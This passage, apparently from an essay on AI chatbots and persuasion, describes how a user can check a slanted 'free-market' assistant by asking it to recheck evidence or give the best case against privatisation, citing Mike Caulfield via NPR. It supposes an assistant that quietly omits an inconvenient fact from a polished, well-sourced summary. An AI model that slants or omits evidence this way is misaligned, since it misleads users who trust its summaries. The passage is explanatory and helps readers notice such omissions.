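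A user can do a little of this herself. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. She could also ask the free-market assistant for the best evidence against privatisation. A direct question makes an omission easier to notice, because a truth-tracking assistant would have to mention the contractor or visibly avoid the subject. She can't question a newspaper or a feed this way. With the assistant, though, she still has to think of the question, and nothing in a smooth, well-sourced summary prompts her to.
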